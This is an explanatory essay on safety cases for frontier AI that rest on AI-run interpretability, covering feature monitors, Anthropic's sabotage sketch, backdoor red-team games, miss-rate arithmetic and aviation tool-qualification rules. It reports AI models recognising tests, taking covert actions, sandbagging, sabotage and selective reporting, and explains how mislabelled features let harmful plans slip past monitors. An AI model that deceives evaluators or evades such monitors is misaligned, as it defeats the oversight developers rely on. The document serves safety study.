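# Safety cases that rest on interpretability work done by AI

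## What a safety case is, and how AI systems came to do interpretability work

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars write them, and researchers are now trying to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the evidence about such a model may come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it processes text. A large model has too much inside it for people to examine, so researchers increasingly give this work to other AI systems. The subject model is the system whose safety is in question, and the AI interpreter is the system that examines its internals. A finding is a statement by the interpreter that someone cites as evidence. A safety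 case that includes findings therefore depends partly on the interpreter being right about the subject model.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case as a "structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a specified setting, such as its training or release. Its fuller definition, taken from a Ministry of Defence standard, also requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). With a safety case,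 the system is instead presumed unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a language model that anyone with a free online account can use. Cut down to five lines, it runs roughly like this:

- Claim: released in this way, the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
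- Argument: a model that lacks the ability to cause such harm will not cause it, even if it tries.
- Subclaim: the model crosses none of the capability limits that the developer set after consulting experts.
- Evidence: test results, a report from external red-teamers (people who try to make the system fail), and a forecast of how far the model could improve after release.
- Scope: the case lapses once the model improves by more than the margin in the tests, which allows for a year of better prompting and tools.

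They offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim it would suffice for a real model. The second line is easy to leave out, but readers need its argument to see why the test results bear on the claim and whether there are enough of them.

The argument from inability no longer works in every case. In its own assessment, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry. For more dangerous models, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing instead that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. The second argument concerns what the model is disposed to do, including when nobody is testing it. Behavioural tests support it only to the extent that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, and OpenAI reports in the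 same assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Evidence from a model's internals might help here. AISI suggests that interpretability could detect misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), with a red team or other evidence to show that the detector is accurate. It also suggests that developers could use interpretability to remove the misalignment. In 2024, Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case based on interpretability.

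### Safety cases for frontier AI at the end of 2026

AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. It set out to produce sketches instead, each a detailed guess at the arguments and evidence that one safety method would need. Two developers had already included safety cases in their policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for its ASL-4 level, a tier of stricter safeguards for more capable models, and Google DeepMind's second level of deployment safeguards called for a safety case validated by a red team.

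OpenAI's position two years later was close to AISI's. On 29 September 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards", as quoted in The Indian Express, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

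By 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The post describes three stages (research, use by employees, public release) and a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI now writes safety cases but does not yet hold them to the standard of the older industries.

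Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed a broader rule, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each agreed capability limit, which is close to a general requirement for safety cases. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor how the models work. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rule.

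### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power. The York group argues that if none of the relevant techniques carries over, that record is no reason to use safety cases for AI, and the documents should be called something else.

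The York group's main complaint is about timing. In established practice, a safety case runs from the start of development until decommissioning. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. In the AI versions, people mostly check whether they can find something dangerous in a model that already exists. The group points out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many.

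They also find faults in the structure of published examples. In one framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. A safety case could easily repeat that mistake with interpretability by resting the claim that a model is honest directly on an AI interpreter's report that it found no sign of deception.

Buhl and colleagues, whom the York group criticises, did note in 2024 that some safety cases start before development and change throughout a system's life. They took deployment as their main example but allowed that a case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. Developers' practice has also changed, which weakens the charge that they look only at the finished model. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and its November post includes reviews at every stage. Neither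 document amounts to the systematic record of hazards that the York group wants.

Buhl and colleagues, citing research by Habli, report little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the older industries that use them, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

The aircraft comparison raises a harder problem. An engineer who chooses an alloy can predict a good deal about how the part will behave, but developers of language models have much less of that kind of knowledge. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes developers as "sort of growing" a model. A record of careful decisions during training is worth less if nobody can trace a decision to its effect on the model. Feakins and colleagues expect formal and quantitative methods to struggle with such systems, and they note that frontier AI lacks the industry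 standards from which engineers elsewhere derive their safety requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Developers could not learn from standards alone how training shaped a model, which is the sort of thing interpretability researchers are trying to find out.

### The basic tools of interpretability

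As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers first looked for individual neurons (positions in that list) that each matched one concept, and mostly failed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example of what they found instead, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Combinations like these let a model with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts. A feature is such a combination, or more exactly a direction in activation space that appears to stand for a concept.

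A probe is the simplest way to look for a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept. Suppose a model has three neurons and its activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on text about cats. A researcher can take that as the cat direction and score any new activation by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. An activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.665 and one of (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.035, so the first matches the cat direction much better. Real probes usually learn their direction from labelled examples. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

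A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a way to get a list of features without naming them in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a long dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here the *d*s are the directions and the *f*s measure how strongly each one is active. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the *f*s. The penalty pushes most of them to zero, so a handful of directions accounts for each activation. The procedure does not assign meanings to the directions, so somebody still has to look at the text on which each one is active and work out what, if anything, it stands for.

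Researchers test whether a feature matters to the output by changing the model's activations as it runs. Steering means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and watching how the output changes. Activation patching means copying activations from one run into another. For example, researchers might prompt a model for the city of the Eiffel Tower in one run and the city of the Colosseum in another. If copying the activations at one point from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that point carries information about which city to name. Researchers can repeat such tests to assemble a circuit, a set of features or components and the connections between them that together carry out some step of the model's computation.

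### From labelling neurons to designing experiments

Labelling was the first part of this work that AI systems took over. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. At one minute per neuron, a person would have needed about 5,000 hours. GPT-4 received pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each word, and wrote a short description. It then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the description alone, and the description was scored on how well the predictions matched the real values. Most descriptions scored poorly, but the design mattered more than the results because people no longer had to write or grade the descriptions.

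Researchers soon applied AI labelling to the features from sparse autoencoders too, with early success on very small models. Astral Codex Ten describes disappointing results after that, in 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. In practical uses such as lie detection, the feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods. Some of these problems come from the features and some from the labels, and a reader who sees only the labels cannot tell which.

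Meanwhile, AI systems took on more of the investigation. In 2024 a group at MIT built MAIA, an agent for studying vision models. It proposes what a neuron responds to, generates or edits images to test the idea, runs them through the subject model and revises its hypothesis. Anthropic followed in 2025 with auditing agents that investigate a whole language model for hidden flaws and can use interpretability tools. Unlike a labeller, which answers a set question, these agents also choose which experiments to run and which to leave out. If an agent reports finding nothing wrong, a reviewer therefore needs to know which experiments it ran.

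Anthropic has also trained models to put activations directly into words. Its natural language autoencoders, which The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes, have two parts. One turns an activation into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together and rewards them when the rebuilt activation matches the original. The descriptions read like plausible accounts of what the model being studied is representing, but because the reward is for reconstruction, the two parts could in principle settle on wording that carries the right information and still misleads a human reader.

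### What developers do with internal evidence

Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. It declined to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder reports that signs of test recognition in the activations exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while recognition in the written reasoning stayed near zero in most. The AI interpreter did the central step of this analysis by writing the descriptions on which those figures depend.

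The finding mainly weakens a safety conclusion, because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test, though it is hard to say how much weaker. In earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took covert actions more often when researchers removed signs of test awareness from their reasoning, which suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a lot about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So even a correct finding that a model recognised a test would not show how the model behaves outside it.

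OpenAI uses model internals mostly to flag possible problems. Its monitoring system runs classifiers on the activations at every token the model produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated investigators then examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. Likely serious violations go to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of what it monitors. OpenAI also lists activation classifiers among its safeguards against cyber misuse. This kind of evidence supports the argument that safeguards will work, and a red team can test it by trying to get past the classifiers. It gives much less support to the claim that a model has no harmful disposition.

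OpenAI relies on behavioural evidence for that claim. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment the primary lever against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. Its safety summary for the same model cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI measures alignment through fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It plans to make the agents' searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases. AI systems would then do much of the investigating behind a safety case, but they would study the model's behaviour rather than its activations.

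Interpretability may be used more during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including the interpretability company Goodfire, which will analyse models as they are being trained. The work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who could use it to correct a model before it is finished, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

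## Stating which claims depend on the AI interpreter

Some errors by an AI interpreter would invalidate a safety case, while others would barely affect it. To tell which are which, a reviewer has to trace each finding to the claims that depend on it. The interpretability sketch that Anthropic published in 2024 is detailed enough for this.

It is one of three sketches, each written as if by a developer whose model might be able to cause a catastrophe and might also be able to sabotage the checks on it. Its evidence is hypothetical and deliberately optimistic, and Anthropic thinks none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

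### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

The imagined developer worries about three kinds of sabotage. The model could do damage inside the company over many separate interactions, for example by putting subtle vulnerabilities into code. It could behave well or feign weakness in tests and act differently after release. It could also undermine safety procedures that use it, including automated interpretability. The developer answers with these claims:

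- C1.1: The model cannot sabotage the company or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor that watches its features.
- C1.1.1, which supports C1.1: The method for finding features will very probably detect any concerning pattern of reasoning that occurs often enough to cause a bad outcome.
- C1.2: The model cannot adapt its apparent abilities or motives to whether it is in a test without the developer catching it.

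To set up the monitor, the developer trains sparse autoencoders or something similar on every layer and lists human concepts that matter for sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. A weaker model, which showed no worrying ability in the sabotage tests, labels every feature and picks out those related to the listed concepts. Separately, the developer instructs or steers the subject model to misbehave and notes which features activate. People then examine only the features flagged by these searches and rate them as moderate concern (deception, for instance) or high concern (intent to carry out a harmful plan). During use, the session ends if a high-concern feature activates. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

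C1.2 relies on a "truth" feature, a direction that affects whether the model treats a statement as true. Before a test, the developer tells the model either that this is a test or that a real person is using it unmonitored, and steers the truth feature so that the model acts as if the statement were true. If the model performs no better after the second statement than after the first, and never takes an opportunity to misbehave, the developer concludes that it is not adapting to tests.

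Four validations support all this, and they differ in how much they reveal about the labels.

| Validation | What the developer does | What it reveals about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| V1.1 | Checks on three model organisms that some features of concern activate whenever the model misbehaves but not in harmless situations, and that switching them off prevents the misbehaviour | Whether labelling worked for these three kinds of flaw |
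| V1.2 | Estimates how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only in a specific context), then trains the dictionary on enough data to include features for one | Nothing, since a feature can be in the dictionary under the wrong label |
| V1.3 | Checks when the truth feature is active and whether steering it changes behaviour as predicted | Whether the truth feature deserves its name |
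| V1.4 | Has a red team build misaligned models, which a blue team tries to catch using the whole procedure | Whether labelling errors let any of these models through |

### Where a wrong label breaks the argument

The most damaging error is a harmless-sounding label on a concerning feature. Unless the prompting and steering experiments flag that feature, nobody examines it and the monitor does not track it. C1.1.1 is then false for any plan that uses no other concerning feature, and C1.1 fails with it. The monitor raises no alert, just as it would with a safe model. An alarming label on a harmless feature matters much less. It wastes reviewers' time and may end some harmless sessions, but it doesn't make the model look safer than it is.

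C1.2 could also fail if the "truth" feature really tracks a confident tone. Steering it would then make the model write more confidently without changing what it believes about the test. The model would behave the same under both statements because its belief hadn't changed, and the developer would take this as evidence of safety. V1.3 is meant to catch this mistake. The developer also compares how active the features of concern are under each statement, but this comparison misses any concerning feature with a harmless label.

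V1.1 has two versions. In the one that takes less work, the developer labels the features of the base model once and checks that they still detect misalignment in the model organisms trained from it. In the other, the developer repeats the entire procedure, including labelling, on each model organism without using any information about how that model was trained. This tests the labeller three times instead of once.

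Several of the many limitations Anthropic lists would remain even with a perfect labeller. There may be no set of features that separates harmful from harmless reasoning, because a feature for intending harm should also activate when the model writes about Voldemort. Whether a feature is worrying may depend on the circuit it belongs to, and then a label for the feature alone could not be enough to tell. The dictionary may lack important features, which is especially hard to rule out for backdoors planted through poisoned training data. Features may change over a long conversation. Steering may also produce activations so unusual that the model detects something odd.

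The tests also have limitations. Real misalignment may arise differently from the misalignment in the model organisms. Model organisms are also hard to make, so a blue team that plays many rounds may learn to catch only the few kinds available. It's also unclear whether it counts as success if the blue team loses once, then improves its procedure and wins every later round. These gaps are serious because Anthropic describes the red-blue game as the final backstop for the whole case. Even a correct alarm may be hard to investigate, because researchers cannot read the sessions of customers who have been promised privacy.

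### Six subclaims

In the sketch, C1.1.1 covers a lot of ground. A method can fail to detect concerning reasoning for several unrelated reasons, and evidence against one of them may say nothing about the others. A safety case that relies on an AI interpreter may need up to six subclaims:

1. The interpreter examined everything relevant.
2. It missed few concerning items.
3. Its descriptions match what the parts of the model cause.
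4. The descriptions hold in deployment.
5. The interpreter reported honestly.
6. The finding applies to the current model.

A developer can support the claim of full coverage by stating which layers, features and inputs the interpreter examined and how much of the model's activity they account for. That last figure depends on how the unexplained part is measured. Researchers call the part that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they use the term for different quantities. Some measure how much of the activations the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and others how much of a traced computation runs through the unexplained remainder. A developer who claims 95% coverage has to state what the 95% is a share of.

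Good reconstruction may not mean that the dictionary contains the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in all 200 runs, yet no run recovered the full set of features. The typical similarity between learned and true directions was 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0.95 counted as success. Some features in the data systematically occurred together, and the runs covered only ten of 165 planned conditions, so recovery may be better in real models. A larger dictionary may help less than expected, because *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that many of the extra features are narrower versions of existing ones.

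The best evidence for a low miss rate is a test with known answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid confessing it. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses another model to generate varied text for the subject model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than this tool, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

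The results also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. There is therefore no single miss rate, and a developer would have to argue that naturally occurring flaws resemble the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the planted flaws may be easier to find. However, stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 now exist, and they may do better.

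Labellers usually describe a feature from the text on which it is active, which doesn't establish what the feature does. To show that a description matches a feature's effects, the developer has to switch the feature off or steer it, as in V1.1, and should do so in many contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same features in different contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the model's predictions. Hoang also warns that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects, and that selecting features by when they are active can miss ones that change the output. The labeller in Anthropic's sketch selects features in roughly this way, although the steering experiments provide another way to find such features.

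Descriptions that work on test data may fail on what users send. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a monitor does not raise an error when its features stop tracking the right concepts. They recommend measuring performance continuously on live data and testing against inputs designed to make the tools fail. If a model will hold long conversations, the developer should also check that features keep their meaning late in a conversation.

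The subclaim about honest reporting can fail even if the interpreter isn't trying to deceive anyone. Barez and colleagues note that language models may report positive results selectively or fit their explanations to what they think the user wants. A complete log of the interpreter's experiments would let reviewers look for omissions and rerun a sample of them. Anthropic's sketch relies mainly on a labeller too weak to deceive, but that labeller may also be too weak to understand the subtlest features.

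For the last subclaim, the developer needs to record exactly which versions of the subject model and the interpreter produced the finding, and to repeat the analysis after further training. The version of V1.1 that uses fewer resources also requires evidence that features keep their meaning as the base model is trained into the finished one.

### Presence claims and absence claims

A finding does not always need all six subclaims. If the interpreter reports a feature linked to deception, that is a presence claim, and people can inspect the evidence by reading the text on which the feature is active and by steering the feature to see what changes. The claim needs neither full coverage nor a low miss rate, because it does not depend on how many other features the interpreter overlooked. Reviewers can also check for dishonesty by repeating the experiment.

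An absence claim, such as "the model has no other features for harmful plans", gives people nothing to inspect. They can repeat the search, but if the method can't detect something, the second search will miss it too. An absence claim therefore needs all six subclaims, and the first two are the hardest to support.

Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. There could still be one in the other 70%. They advise researchers to state the limits of the search, for instance by reporting that they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component contributes to an output). Reviewers can check this narrower claim. But a safety case usually needs a claim about the whole model, so its author still has to argue that nothing dangerous lies outside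 the part examined.

In Anthropic's sketch, C1.1 depends on an absence claim, because a lack of alerts from the monitor is reassuring only if no important feature went unflagged. C1.2 depends largely on a presence claim, that some direction changes what the model treats as true, and on a comparison of behaviour that people can run themselves. Reviewers who distrust the labeller could still accept much of the argument for C1.2 if V1.3 is convincing, but they would have little reason to accept C1.1 without strong results from V1.1 and V1.4.

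### An example with one million features

Suppose a dictionary contains one million features, of which 200 are concerning. The interpreter misses 5% of the concerning features and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 190 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,800 |

People now have about 1,190 features to review. At five minutes each, that takes around 100 hours, compared with more than 80,000 for the full million. Good reviewers will throw out the roughly 1,000 false alarms and keep the 190 concerning features. The ten misses are not on their list, so even a perfect review would not find them.

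If misses are independent, the chance that the interpreter misses nothing is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035%. For a 95% chance of catching all 200, the miss rate would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. Misses may well not be independent, which would change these probabilities but not the expected number of misses.

People could also check a random sample of all the features. Barez and colleagues suggest reviewing 5%, for example, without telling the reviewers which ones the automated checks flagged. Here, that would mean reviewing 50,000 features over more than 4,000 hours, with a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten misses. Letting the interpreter flag more features would take less time, and people already remove the false alarms. If accepting a false-alarm rate of 1% brought the miss rate down to 1%, reviewers would have about 10,200 features to examine, which would take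 roughly 850 hours. The expected number of misses would fall to two, and the chance of missing nothing would rise to 13%.

But V1.1 in Anthropic's sketch is meant to support only the claim that highly concerning reasoning cannot happen without activating at least one feature of high concern, so the interpreter does not need to find every concerning feature. Suppose that a harmful plan activates three concerning features and that the interpreter misses each one independently with a probability of 5%. It misses all three with a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Even across 100 such plans, each using different features, the chance that at least one escapes the monitor is about 1.2%.

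The developer now needs evidence that harmful plans activate several concerning features and that the interpreter rarely misses all of them together. The second condition is doubtful if the dictionary has split one concept into several narrow features, because the interpreter might mislabel them all for the same reason. If it always misses all three or none, the chance that a plan escapes detection goes back up to 5%. The flagged features must also activate rarely enough in harmless use for the monitor to act on them.

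The weaker claim is easier to test, though, because developers can count how many of the model organisms' harmful plans get past the monitor. Nobody can directly measure what share of a model's concerning features the interpreter missed, because in practice nobody knows how many there are.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can support very confident safety claims about superintelligent systems. He used to accept a popular argument for the field, that people have to look inside a deceptive AI because it can say whatever they want to hear but would find its internal processing much harder to fake. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains that he now thinks interpretability also fails the standard this argument applies to behavioural methods, because its tools make errors and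 miss things even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

His argument is strongest against claims that something is absent from a model. He asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He is more optimistic that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find misalignment is little evidence that the model is aligned.

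Nanda also admits he cannot predict what would happen if large numbers of advanced AI systems did this research, perhaps by inspecting every feature in detail. AI interpreters are an early version of that idea. They could greatly reduce the number of unexamined features, but inspecting every feature would not reveal what the dictionary leaves out.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter agrees in principle but knows of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A further reply suggests that a reconstruction built from features might carry over things nobody understands, for example in the exact strengths of the features.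 Developers would then be running more of the original model than they thought.

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. An unreliable method is useful if it catches some of what the others miss. Barez and colleagues recommend the same approach, and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give interpretability a similarly limited role. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and break down the risk like this:

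P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Interpretability could help show that the middle term is low by catching a scheming model before release. Balesni and colleagues treat this only as a supporting argument because they consider the science behind alignment arguments too immature to be the main basis of a safety case. Their core arguments are that the model cannot scheme, that it could not cause unacceptable harm by scheming, or that control measures would stop it.

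AuditBench shows that a tool can lower an investigator's overall success rate and still help it find some behaviors. With transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations, the investigator succeeded in 30.9% of runs, down from 35.5% without them. But the number of runs in which it identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong rose from 17 to 41 out of 64. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37, partly because the investigator relied too much on the transcripts. Developers might therefore get more from separate investigations than from giving one investigator every tool.

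When a feature monitor is one of several safeguards, the safety case only has to show that it catches a certain share of the harmful plans that get past the others. If it catches half of those plans, it halves the remaining risk, even though C1.1 would fail if the monitor missed half of all harmful plans. The developer has to measure this share on plans that evade the other safeguards, because a monitor could catch half of all harmful plans and still miss every one that gets past the others.

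## How safety standards decide when a software tool can be trusted

Engineers use software tools to build safety-critical software. A compiler turns their source code into the program that runs on an aircraft, and an analysis tool searches the code for mistakes. If the compiler inserts an error or the analysis tool misses one, the aircraft may fly with a fault that nobody knows about. Under the main safety standards, developers must therefore qualify some of their tools, which means producing evidence that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. These standards were not written with frontier AI in mind, but an AI interpreter does much the same job as an analysis tool, so a reviewer can use the same rules to decide how much evidence of its reliability to ask for.

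The standards share a basic rule that a tool needs qualification if its errors could cause harm and nothing later in the process would catch them. DO-330, the aviation standard for tools, requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, a preliminary comparison of three standards, shows that ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has almost the same condition. Verification here usually combines reviews, analyses and tests. If engineers verify a compiler's output thoroughly enough, they don't have to qualify the compiler.

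Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, said in a 2015 talk, *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, that a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. This standard is hard to apply to an AI interpreter because people don't label whole dictionaries of features, so there is no human miss rate to compare with the AI's.

### Aviation's three criteria and five levels

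DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades software by the worst result of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). It also has three criteria for tools:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
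- Criterion 3: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, but the developer claims credit only for that check.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest. Cofer gives the levels below, which agree with the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator's guidance on the standard.

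| Tool criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Lawford illustrates criterion 2, the least obvious, with a developer who uses a tool to prove that code meets its detailed requirements and therefore skips the unit tests. DO-178C relies on several checks in a row to catch what any one of them misses. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that using a tool this way removes one of those checks, so the tool needs more evidence behind it.

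TQL-4 adds 24 objectives to the 14 in TQL-5, by a count that Lawford reproduces. At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do, installs it properly, tests it and keeps records. The user needs no information from the tool's maker about how it works. At TQL-4, the file must also include requirements for everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and evidence that the tool meets those requirements. Cofer describes the objectives from TQL-4 upwards as essentially the same as those for the safety-critical software itself.

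### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262 reaches its classification by another route. Developers first assess a tool's impact. They choose TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. They then assess how likely they are to prevent or detect a malfunction: TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. The two answers give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

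| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that a TCL1 tool needs no qualification because either it cannot affect safety or the developer's existing process is very likely to catch its errors. The same tool can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another, depending on what happens to its output. For TCL2 and TCL3, itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists four methods: confidence from past use, evaluation of the maker's development process, validation by testing, and development of the tool under a safety standard. The choice depends partly on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which rises from A to D with the danger of the function being built. itemis reports that validation and development under a safety standard are the recommended methods for high classifications.

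IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has three classes. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, gives examples of each:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the running code or its data.
- T2 tools, such as static analysers, support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one in the code.
- T3 tools, such as optimising compilers, produce output that contributes to the running code or its data.

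The class depends on what the tool does, whether or not anyone checks its output. EL-Sayed, who works for the safety certification company UL Solutions, objects that, as a result, a modelling tool used in safety analysis counts as T1 if it generates no code. Nobody then has to assess or qualify the tool, even though a mistake in the analysis could affect safety.

A draft third edition would fix this by considering more factors. According to EL-Sayed, developers would grade the tool's possible errors, how seriously they could affect safety, and how likely they are to be detected. Tools whose errors matter would then need one of four levels of evidence, with 4 the strictest, unless the safety impact is low and users would catch any error directly in the tool's input or output.

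### Classifying an AI interpreter

To apply these schemes to an AI interpreter, suppose that the subject model is as dangerous as level A software and that only the checks in the left-hand column would catch the interpreter's errors.

| Use of the interpreter | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508, current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People verify everything it reports | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification | T2 |
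| Its search replaces a search by people | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL3 | T2 |
| Its search also justifies cutting another check, such as red-teaming | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TCL3 | T2 |
| Its labels decide which features a monitor tracks in deployment | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | TCL3 | T3 |

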